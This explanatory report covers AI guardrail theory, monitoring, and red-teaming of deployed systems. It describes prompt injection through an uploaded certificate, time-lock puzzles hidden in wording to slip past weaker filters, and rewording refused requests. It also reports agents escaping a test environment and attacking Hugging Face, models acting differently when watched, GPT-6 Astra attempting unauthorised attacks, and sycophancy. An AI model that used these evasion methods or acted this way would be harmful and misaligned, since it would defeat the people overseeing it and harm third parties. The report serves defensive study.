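*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), a follow-up inspired by Vassilev's work, has a similar gap. Hasan considers statements with two parts: that an AI system's output complies with a policy, and that the record of the interaction has a complexity above n. For large n, no fixed proof system can prove both parts. Hasan concludes that some compliant outputs must lack a proof of compliance, but the complexity part alone may be what makes the statement unprovable. If a policy allows everything, proving compliance is trivial, and the combined statement is still unprovable.

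### Rules that no guardrail can enforce perfectly

A guardrail that refuses everything stops all harmful material, but it isn't useful because it also blocks harmless material. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) therefore define a perfect guard as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

If the model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given text breaks the policy. The proof is short because a perfect guard would itself provide such an algorithm.

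An algorithm can check any text for banned phrases, so the airline could perfectly enforce a rule that its agent must never write "guaranteed refund". A ban on false statements is undecidable if it covers all of arithmetic, because no algorithm can separate every true arithmetical statement from every false one. There is also no algorithm that can determine, for every program, whether the program's text will lead it to perform a harmful action when run. Any guard enforcing an undecidable policy misclassifies infinitely many texts, and if it blocks everything forbidden, it must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

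This theorem does not apply directly to real models, since they too have a maximum output length. They have finitely many possible outputs, so a perfect guard always exists in principle, as a table with the right verdict for each output. Nobody could build the table, since there are about 10^143 texts of just 100 characters using 26 letters and a space. A particular policy may have a much simpler guard, but someone has to find it.

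Blocking more than necessary can also do harm, as Amer and colleagues point out, by withholding a warning or a remedy that someone needs. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) model a related problem as a game between an attacker, a defender and an AI system whose advice both can read. They prove that giving public advice that helps the defender involves a fundamental trade-off.

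### "Solve this puzzle, then open the safe"

Agents often write programs and run them, so a guardrail may have to judge code before it runs. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that can read the code and has no time limit. It uses two rulebooks, one for programs it may allow and one for programs it must refuse. Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

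Suppose the rule is that a program must never open the safe, and an agent submits a program that runs some other computation and then opens the safe. This program obeys the rule exactly when that computation never finishes. A rulebook that could correctly identify every program that obeys the rule could therefore identify every computation that never finishes. Alan Turing's work on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, shows that this is impossible.

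One such program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has proved or disproved, no such number exists. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, and the safe stayed closed. To certify that the safe will never open, the gatekeeper would need a proof of the conjecture.

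It is much easier to show that a program breaks the rule than to show that it never will. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, anyone can confirm this by running it for 5,000 steps. Monitoring can therefore catch every violation of a prohibition, but no checkable rulebook can prove every safe program safe.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that the same asymmetry applies to security testing. One working exploit proves that a system has a vulnerability, but no number of failed attacks proves that it has none. A stronger AI attacker will find more exploits in the same time, but its failure to find one still doesn't prove that none exist. The paper discusses the agents that escaped from an OpenAI test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined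 several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

For two other kinds of rule, Pérez-Acle proves that even violations can be impossible to confirm:

- *Confidentiality* requires a program to publish the same output whatever the value of a secret. Two runs with different secrets may match for a million steps and then diverge. If one run publishes a number and the other publishes nothing, the second run may be leaking information by staying silent, or it may just be slow.
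- *Responsiveness* requires every customer to get an answer eventually. Answering a thousand customers does not prove that the next one will get an answer. A customer who has waited for a year may still get one tomorrow.

Adding a deadline makes such rules checkable. If the airline requires an answer within two minutes, it can wait two minutes and check whether one arrived. But no checker can always be both correct and much faster than running the program until the deadline. Any checker that much faster fails on a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted before the deadline, such as opening the safe if the checker predicted it wouldn't.

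A similar argument shows that no rulebook that certifies only safe programs can certify all of them. For any such rulebook, someone can write a program that searches it for the program's own certificate and does something unsafe if it finds one. The rulebook cannot contain that certificate, because the program would then be unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe but uncertified. If someone adds the program to the rulebook, the same method produces a new safe program that the longer rulebook doesn't certify.

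This is the endless updating that Vassilev wanted to prove necessary, except that the programs left out are safe ones. A gatekeeper that rejects every program it cannot certify will turn away some harmless ones, but it never has to let a harmful one through. Pérez-Acle's examples of this approach include the eBPF verifier, which screens programs that extend the core of an operating system and admits only those it can prove safe.

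Pérez-Acle also tested how often the problem arises by chance, using 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps caught all the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. With 16 steps, the share missed at 24 instructions fell to 2.9%, and with 32 steps to 0.2%. Tests of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

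However long the confidentiality tests ran beyond 64 steps, they still wrongly rejected 0.03% to 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. In the cases Pérez-Acle examined, both runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one always appeared ahead of the other.

Programs written to defeat a particular gatekeeper gave very different results from random programs. Pérez-Acle built eight gatekeepers and tested each against a program written to defeat it, under eight time limits. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time was right in every test, while the other seven, including one that ran it for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden command, were always wrong. Random programs are a poor stand-in for what an agent would write, but the contrast shows that a low error rate on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of how a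 gatekeeper will handle deliberate attacks.

Watching actions as they happen avoids much of this difficulty. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action beforehand and can block it. The airline cannot always tell from an agent's code whether the agent will ever refund more than $500, but the airline's payment system can reject every refund above that amount. This does not help when the text itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon, because the monitor would have to judge the text before releasing it.

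### When the filter is weaker than the model

Developers usually want a filter that uses much less computation than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this difference with a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve.

The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking message. Many messages can be worded in several equally natural ways, such as "hello" or "hi", and "trip" or "journey". The attacker uses the digits of the puzzle to choose between them. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish this message from an ordinary one.

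The theorem applies only to filters that accept ordinary messages, so it doesn't cover a filter that refuses everything. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. Its main limit is that it proves only that *some* model can be attacked in this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct is contrived. The model has to decode the message, solve the puzzle and obey the result, which ordinary chatbots are not built to do. They reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016.

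Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers. It holds even for filters that use more computing time than the model, but it depends on a specially constructed standard of harm. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That conclusion is too strong for existing models, because a filter may well be able to detect their hidden messages. But the work does give developers a good reason not to rely on a low-compute filter alone to protect a much more capable model.

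### How often attacks succeed and what they cost

These theorems concern the worst case. Even if no guard can enforce a rule perfectly, one may still almost never fail in ordinary use, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. *What AI Cannot Solve* makes a similar point about cryptography, noting that even when a problem is impossible to solve in general, the particular cases used in a code may not be hard to break.

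A low average error rate offers little protection against attackers, because they choose the inputs on which the guard fails. Amer and colleagues give α × σ × λ as a lower bound on the expected loss per use, where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the probability that an attacker succeeds, and λ is the minimum loss from a success. The guard's accuracy with honest users does not affect this bound. Suppose one in 10,000 of the airline's conversations comes from an attacker, 5% of attackers succeed, and each success costs at least $1,000. The expected loss is then at least half a cent per conversation, or $500 a day for 100,000 daily conversations.

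Vassilev's practical advice addresses these quantities, although the theorem does not. In NIST's announcement, it has three parts:

- Red teams should search constantly for new adversarial prompts.
- Developers should keep updating guardrails against the prompts that the red teams discover.
- Organisations should prepare for attacks that succeed, by limiting the damage and recovering quickly.

Vassilev wants to make attacking an AI system "financially prohibitive" by raising the cost of finding a new exploit beyond what attackers can afford.

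Suppose a fraudster spends $5,000 worth of time finding a prompt that makes an airline's agent pay a false refund of $300. If the prompt works 100 times before the airline fixes the weakness, the fraudster collects $30,000. If the airline caps automatic refunds at $100 and fixes the weakness after 20 refunds, the fraudster collects $2,000 and loses $3,000. Red-teaming makes a working prompt take longer to find, because the easier ones have already been found and blocked. Updates reduce the number of times the prompt works, and the cap limits the loss each time.

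Making attacks cost more than they are worth may be harder for AI than for ordinary software, where finding and using an unknown vulnerability has often taken the resources of a state. Vassilev notes that human language gives attackers an almost unlimited number of ways to disguise what they want. Attackers can also reuse an exploit against other companies whose systems have the same weakness, so an attack that loses money against one airline may make money against ten. Some attackers are not seeking money, and stopping them requires making an attack cost more than they can afford, which is far more for a hostile state than for a fraudster.

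## How is a deployed AI system monitored, and what does monitoring miss?

To notice attacks and mistakes in time to limit the damage, developers and their business customers record what an AI system does, use software to flag suspicious cases, and have people review some of them. Security teams have long watched company networks for intruders in much the same way. The method works well for common failures and for misuse that one group repeats many times. Rare failures are harder to catch because false alarms far outnumber them, and some harms are not visible in any single conversation. Developers also cannot monitor models that other people run on their own computers.

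### From the log to the response

The airline's monitoring starts with a log that records, for each conversation, the time, the account, the versions of the model and system prompt, every message, and every action the agent took with its tools. Security teams keep a *central log*, which gathers records from many machines so that an analyst can follow an intruder from one to the next. The airline needs one too, because the chat record may show only that the agent promised a refund, while the payment system's record shows where the money went. Joining such records is often difficult, and experts told Rao and colleagues, for their NIST report, that logging across many separate machines was a problem.

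Software then searches the log for signs of trouble. A *detection rule* is a fixed pattern, such as more than three refunds to one card in an hour. Rules take little computing power, and staff can see exactly why a rule raised an alert, but each rule catches only what its author thought of. Classifiers can flag messages based on their meaning, for example when a customer is trying to talk the agent out of its instructions. Some classifiers check a message before the agent acts on it and can block it. Others work through the log later, when they can use more computing power and look at everything an account has done, but the refund may already have gone out by then.

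The airline should also review a random sample of conversations, including ones that no rule or classifier flagged. The sample shows how common each kind of failure is and can reveal problems that no one wrote a rule for. But like a small test before release, it will probably miss rare failures.

Grouping similar cases saves reviewers time, because they can handle 40 complaints about the same wrong baggage fee as one problem. It can also reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as the same story about a lost booking coming from 30 new accounts.

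People then review the remaining cases. In security, *alert triage* means sorting alerts by urgency, closing the false ones and investigating the rest. Reviewers *escalate* a serious case by passing it to someone with more expertise or authority. At the airline, a reviewer might correct a single wrong refund but would need a manager to switch off the refund tool.

The response to a problem found by monitoring can range from correcting one answer to banning an account, changing a guardrail or withdrawing a model. Organisations do not always decide in advance how they will respond. One expert told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

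Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company handles deliberate misuse of its Claude models. Investigators work out what the users were doing and, if they can, who they are. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, and shares some of them with governments and other companies. Security teams call such shared information about attackers and their methods *threat intelligence*. Sharing it matters because a banned user can move to another company's model. In one case described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about banned users who had returned to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then found an account using Claude to write Kenyan political posts, in batches of 50, meant to look like the views of ordinary citizens.

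### Six things to measure

Rao and colleagues based their six categories of monitoring on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The table gives the question behind each category and one measure the airline could use.

| Category | Question | A measure for the airline's agent |
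|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled refund answers that match the policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Share of replies that take more than ten seconds |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Share of customers who ask for a human after the agent's answer |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Number of suspected prompt injections per day |
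| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Share of eligible passengers whom the agent tells about their right to compensation |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people widely? | Difference in refund rates between customers who write in different languages |

Security took up a larger share of the papers than of the workshop discussions, where experts talked more about human factors. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting how people use and understand AI systems. But their counts measure how often a subject came up, which is weak evidence of how much harm it causes.

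Choosing a measure can create its own problems. Workshop participants mentioned *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people try to improve their score on it. If the airline rewards its staff for reducing requests for a human, they might make the request button harder to find. Participants also warned of the *streetlight effect*, looking where data is easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be. For example, the airline might track reply times because they are much easier to measure than whether customers understood the reply.

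### How to detect drift

*Drift* is a change in a system's inputs or performance after release. To detect drift, a team records a baseline for a measure, sets a threshold for how far the measure may move from that baseline, and investigates when the change exceeds the threshold.

Suppose 4% of the airline's conversations in its first month were about cancelled flights. Every day after that, the airline sorts a random sample of 2,000 conversations by topic. Even if nothing changes, the daily share will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. An alarm set three standard deviations above the baseline would go off at about 5.3%. If a storm pushed the share to 30%, the alarm would go off on the first day.

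This alarm detects a change in customers' questions, but it cannot detect whether the agent's answers have become worse. To measure that, the airline needs to know which answers were right. This information is often late, expensive or unavailable, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. The airline might not learn that its agent had misstated a compensation rule until a customer complained months later.

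A partial solution is to ask the agent the same set of questions, with known answers, every day. Because the questions stay the same, a lasting drop in the score suggests that the system has changed, for example because the developer updated the model. But the fixed questions won't cover new topics that customers start asking about.

The choice of baseline also matters. If the airline compares each week only with the week before, a decline of half a percentage point a week, which adds up to 26 points in a year, may never set off an alarm. Comparing each week with the first month will catch the decline but also set off an alarm at every change of season.

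### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct.

The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

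where π is the share of conversations that are harmful (the *base rate*), d is the share of harmful ones that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. When π is tiny, catching more harmful conversations hardly changes the result. A detector that caught all 100 would still produce about 99% false alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 100 times lower, at roughly one in 100,000.

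If each alert took five minutes to review, the developer would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. They would spend nearly all their time closing false alerts, and might start to close real ones out of habit.

A second check on the flagged conversations can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose it also catches 95% of harmful conversations and has a false positive rate of 1%. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it keeps about 90 of the 95 real alerts and only 100 of the 10,000 false ones, so about 47% of the remaining alerts are real. But the system now misses about 10 harmful conversations a day instead of 5. The second check reads only about one conversation in 100, so the developer can afford to use a much larger model for it.

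The two checks' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. A developer may have measured the 1% rate on ordinary conversations, but the second check runs only on conversations that the first detector flagged. Many of the harmless ones will be confusing, such as a novelist's murder scene or a nurse's question about lethal doses, and two classifiers trained on similar examples will tend to misjudge the same conversations. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 false alerts are confusing, and the second check wrongly keeps half of them. It then keeps those 500 and 1% of the other 9,000, for a total of 590 false alerts.

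| Checks | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 90 | 100 | 47% | 16 hours |
| Two, with some shared mistakes | 90 | 590 | 13% | 57 hours |

A developer can measure how much the two checks' mistakes overlap by running the second check on the first one's false alerts. Giving the checks different evidence should reduce the overlap. For example, one could examine the conversation and the other the account's age and payment history.

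Another way to reduce false alerts is to count alerts by account. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten each, and ten accounts produce all 100 harmful conversations. The developer uses the first detector alone and investigates any account with at least three alerts in a day. This would catch all ten harmful accounts almost every time. If false alerts were random, it would flag an honest account only about once every eight days.

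False alerts can recur for the same user, such as a novelist who writes about murder every day. Attackers can spread their work across accounts. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Detectors search for problems that a developer already knows about. To find out what else people are doing, someone could read a large number of conversations, but those may include medical questions, company secrets and confessions. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced a tool that Anthropic built to study patterns across millions of conversations without having staff read them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such tools, divides Clio's work into four stages:

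1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants help with. Its instructions are to leave out personal details.
2. Another model converts these answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and software groups conversations whose numbers are close together. It discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
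3. A third model writes a name and a short description for each group.
4. A fourth model grades each description from 1 to 5 according to how well it protects privacy.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside research groups designed their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and the researchers received only group descriptions and counts. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), by Stanford researchers, found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. A misuse detector would not have found this, because most of these conversations broke no rule.

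The tool's privacy protection also makes its mistakes hard to find. If a question is badly worded, the tool can put conversations in the wrong groups, and no one reads the conversations to check. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, where they could read the originals. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading groups when the tool applied them to Claude conversations.

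The tool can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even when nothing went wrong. The instructions for describing groups also favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable" and not to draw conclusions about harm from questions that force the model to find a problem.

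Discarding small groups protects individuals but hides rare misuse. If 100 conversations in 10 million are harmful, a sample of 250,000 will contain two or three, far below a minimum group size of 50. The behaviour would have to occur in about one conversation in 5,000 to reach that minimum. Tools like this are therefore better at revealing unexpected but fairly common problems than at finding a few dangerous users. When the tool reveals misuse, Anthropic gives the group descriptions and counts to its safeguards team.

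To test the privacy of the results, Anthropic gave them to specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They could not identify anyone but did link one group to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will improve privacy but hide more of the rare behaviour.

*Urania* (2025) describes a similar tool that offers a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy*. Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor that the tool's operator chooses. The tool achieves this partly by adding random noise to its results. The guarantee holds even if a model fails to detect a name or address, but the noise makes small groups the hardest to measure.

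### What developers have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish cases of misuse they have detected. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched their behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' techniques that security teams already used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) covers a scam network apparently based in Cambodia and a probably Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers more scams and four covert influence operations.

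Anthropic's September 2026 report gives enough dates for one case to estimate how long detection took. Someone used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news websites. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic traced the network to an advertising company in France and concluded that the company took whichever political side a client paid for.

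Rewriting a news story is an ordinary request, so a single conversation would have revealed little. Comparing many requests revealed more, because the prompts specified the same output format, exact lengths, and three or four links to other articles on the same site. Investigators also found that the websites, which looked independent, shared infrastructure that led back to one operator. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

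The operators had registered the websites over ten weeks in mid-2025 and created most of the fake accounts in June and July, so the signs of coordination on 11 September came roughly two to three months after the operation began. Anthropic does not give the date of the ban, but its report covers only operations it stopped from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least four months after the operators created most of the fake accounts. Anthropic describes the ban as early because few real readers had engaged with the articles. By comparison, OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days because ordinary users could see it.

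Some investigations depended on outsiders. Anthropic found an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from an investigative group. In another case, a politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month using stolen *API keys*, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model. The activity appeared to come from the keys' owners and was mixed in with their normal use.

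Detection also came after Claude had given substantial help. Claude refused to help one user in China write a report for suppressing dissent, but the user reworded the request and got the names of ten citizens to target. In another case of surveillance in China, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

These reports show that monitoring can uncover large, organised misuse, but not what share of misuse it catches, because the developers know only about the cases they found. Anthropic also chose to report its most notable and novel cases, so readers can learn little from them about typical misuse.

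### What monitoring misses

A developer can monitor an AI system only where it has access to it. The developer of an open-weight model receives no logs from the people who download and run it. One expert told Rao and colleagues that such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Users of a monitored model can also move part of their work elsewhere. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards and ran on local models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the software but did not stop the surveillance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly observes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform.

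Even when logs exist, they may be split between companies. The developer of the airline's model may see the prompts but not the refunds, and the airline, which sees the refunds, cannot tell whether the same attacker is targeting its competitors. Neither would see an employee's work on a personal account with another AI company.

Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps that shows what monitoring can miss. Over two weeks in April 2026, the apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users. The apps advertised their service as fully human and charged users for messages. Claude's instructions resembled those for ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments. Models from other developers suggested replies for human workers and produced profile pictures, so no AI company could see the whole scheme in its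 own logs.

Privacy rules remove other evidence. Some business customers use a *zero data retention* service, in which the provider doesn't store their conversations. This protects confidential work, but investigators can't search past conversations for a pattern. In one Anthropic case, a platform used such a service to hide biological research requests from regions where the company does not offer Claude. The investigation began with requests that a classifier had blocked, which shows that live checks can work without stored conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

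Anthropic concluded that providing advanced biological abilities safely requires keeping some data and checking who the users are. Keeping more data puts even honest users at risk, because employees could misuse it, courts could demand it and criminals could steal it. Sharing it can also be unlawful, because activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot pass on without consent, according to one source that Rao and colleagues quote.

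Monitoring also costs money, and experts at NIST's workshops said some organisations avoid it for this reason. Long agent tasks are especially expensive to check, because a reviewer may have to follow hundreds of actions to find the one that mattered. Some developers monitor an agent's written reasoning. Research that Rao and colleagues cite suggests that keeping this reasoning useful to monitors may require accepting a slightly less capable model or higher running costs.

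A user can divide a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for weapons and split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group still got enough help to continue, and it test-fired a guided rocket before Anthropic banned the group. The test appears to have failed. In another case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to help get around European trade controls. Each request, such as those for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, looked mundane on its own. Linking sessions from the same account can reveal such projects, but doing so requires keeping more data about every user.

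Other harms have no attacker and no obvious victim. Suppose an assistant makes a million people slightly more dependent on it for decisions they used to make themselves. Each conversation might look helpful, and no user would have a reason to complain. Detecting the change would require following people over time and comparing them with similar people who did not use the assistant. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, argue that governments should connect information about where companies use AI models, how people use the resulting products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Incident reporting requirements could supply some of this information, but a slight effect on each of a million people may never produce an incident to report.

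An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being monitored. Experts at the workshops asked how to tell whether a model was trying to undermine its own monitoring, and Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as an unsolved problem for security monitoring. The monitoring software can also have weaknesses. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one AI company's monitoring.

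## How is a deployed AI system red-teamed, and what do the results show?

A red team can look for weaknesses that monitoring has not revealed, such as a trick that no customer has tried yet. The testers decide which attacker to imitate, agree on limits with the system's owner, attack the system, and check whether the owner's fixes work. In two large public competitions, attackers got every AI agent to break its rules. It is much harder to tell from such results how safe a particular system is, or whether it is safer than another.

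### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose the airline lets customers attach documents to a refund request. A customer with a non-refundable ticket can send a medical certificate. If the agent accepts the certificate, it sets a waiver, and the refund tool automatically pays up to $100. A month after launching this feature, the airline hires a red team to test it.

The team starts with a threat model. The testers will imitate a fraudster who wants a refund on a ticket that doesn't qualify for one, has a weekend to spend, and can open ordinary customer accounts but cannot reach the airline's staff systems. This gives the testers a definite goal and excludes some attacks, such as editing the system prompt.

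The airline and the team then sign rules of engagement. The testers may attack a copy of the system with invented bookings and a payment tool that records refunds without paying them. On the live system, they may use only five dummy accounts, and they must stop if they see a real customer's data. In the agreement, the airline names a manager who can halt the test at any hour and promises not to sue the testers for work within the agreed limits. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute also includes preparing a test environment and confirming how to escalate problems as part of planning. The airline should also check its contract with the model's developer, because leading developers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith security research, as Sinha and colleagues note.

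Next, the testers map the system by listing everything the agent reads, everything it can do, and the checks in between. The map shows that the refund tool accepts any waiver the agent sets, so the model's judgement is the only check that can stop an uploaded document from triggering a payment.

The testers try four types of attack. They send commands straight to the refund tool, but the payment system rejects them. They also pose as airline staff, keep pressing the agent over long conversations, and hide instructions in a medical certificate. Because the agent's replies vary, they repeat the best version of each of these last three attacks 200 times. Posing as staff never works, persistence works 3 times (1.5%), and hidden instructions work 24 times (12%).

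The team estimates how much a fraudster could gain. The agent saves the waiver in the customer's profile, so one success also brings refunds on later tickets. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, a fraudster who sends the certificate ten times from each of 50 accounts will get a waiver on about 72% of them, or 36 accounts. At $100 per account, that is $3,600 from the first round of tickets. This would not trigger the airline's alarm, which goes off only when daily refunds rise by $10,000.

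The team's report includes the documents and conversations it used, the versions of the model and system prompt, the number of attempts used to calculate each success rate, and the hours spent. It also lists what the team did not test, such as attacks by an employee.

The airline changes the payment system so that a staff member must approve every waiver. It also stops the agent from saving waivers and adds an alarm for sudden rises in waiver requests. When the testers send the certificate another 200 times, the agent still accepts it 22 times, but the payment system pays nothing without approval. The testers then try new attacks to get around the changes. They also send 100 genuine requests to check that sick customers can still get their money. All 100 succeed, though each now takes a day instead of a minute.

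In October 2026, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, which divides such exercises into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The airline's exercise follows much the same order, but the manual gives two activities their own phases.

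One is reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, gives the example of inferring a system's model family from how it refuses unsafe requests. The airline's testers could ask the airline for this information. Working without its help would show what an outsider can learn, but it would leave less time for attacks.

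The other is persistence, or whether a compromise outlasts a single chat, as the saved waiver did. A team that stopped each test when the chat ended would have missed this and underestimated the damage.

### What published exercises leave out

The airline's team attacked both the model and the ordinary software around it. Drawing on an earlier review, Sinha and colleagues compared the exercises in 99 AI papers and 69 security papers, and found none that did both. They also sorted the exercises into stages. The AI papers left out scanning, the exploitation of ordinary software, *pre-engagement* (in which the team and the owner agree on scope and rules), and *vulnerability analysis* (in which the team works out which weaknesses it could exploit).

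A team that agreed on rules with a client but didn't mention them would count as having skipped pre-engagement. Many AI papers may also describe laboratory studies of a model, with no client to sign an agreement. Even so, four stages are missing from all 99 papers, which suggests that researchers have mostly tested models rather than the whole systems attackers would face.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt threat models based on real adversaries. They cite criticism that jailbreak research ignores easier ways to get the same material, such as a web search, and focuses on small gains in success rates rather than the harm that would follow. They advise teams to write down a specific threat model, keep to it, and prioritize weaknesses that attackers are likely to exploit and that would do the most damage. For the airline, this would mean ranking the false certificate well above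 a trick that makes the agent swear.

They also recommend rules of engagement that bind both the owner and the testers. The owner defines the scope, grants legal protection and lets the team publish after a grace period. The testers stay within the limits, demonstrate each weakness and explain how serious it is. Without these rules, an owner can ignore an unwelcome finding, and a tester can cause unauthorised damage.

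Sinha and colleagues also propose that AI red teams share tools that keep logs, let others reproduce results and work with existing security software. Security testers already share large, well-maintained collections of tools, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, which automate common steps. AI red-teaming tools, by contrast, are largely research code that often goes unmaintained and leaves out much of the software around the model. Criminals can use shared tools too, but Sinha and colleagues argue that the tools still favour defenders, who can find and patch weaknesses before deployment.

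### What Microsoft learned from over 100 products

Microsoft's AI red team has tested whole products for years. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight lessons from this work. It describes every finding by the system, the person the team imitated, the techniques used, the weakness and the impact. The person need not be an attacker, so the scheme can also record a case in which an honest customer gets a false answer about refunds.

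The team found that an attacker can often fool a model with a hand-written prompt or text placed on an image, without the mathematical methods researchers have developed for calculating which input will work. Attackers can also target the software around the model, which a test of the model alone would not cover. In one AI product for processing videos, the team found an outdated software component that let an attacker reach internal systems with a malicious video file.

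Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red-teaming from safety benchmarks. Benchmarks make models easier to compare because every model gets the same questions, while a red team can look for harms specific to one product. They recommend *break-fix cycles*, in which a team attacks the system, developers fix the problems, and the team attacks again, often for several rounds. They do not expect this work ever to be complete.

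Since then, the team has looked for more help from outside Microsoft, because no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise needed. In July 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced the External Red Team Alliance, which has given unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can take part in tests. Microsoft now describes outside expertise as essential in many cases. The announcement gives no results yet, so it is not evidence that the wider network finds more problems.

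### Automation, people and old attacks

Much of a red team's work is repetitive, and software can do it. As in the early experiments by Perez and colleagues, one model can write the attacks while another judges the replies. The attacking model can also use each judgement to revise its next prompt. Microsoft's team built an open-source tool, PyRIT, to automate this work. Two testers typing by hand might manage a few hundred tries in a day, while automation lets a team try thousands of variations and repeat each one enough times to estimate how often it works.

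Models can also simulate the setting of a test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) examined whether an unreleased model would attack outside targets during a cybersecurity test. Language models simulated everything the agent did and saw, so no action could affect a real computer. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result describes the model's tendencies and not how often the released product would succeed.

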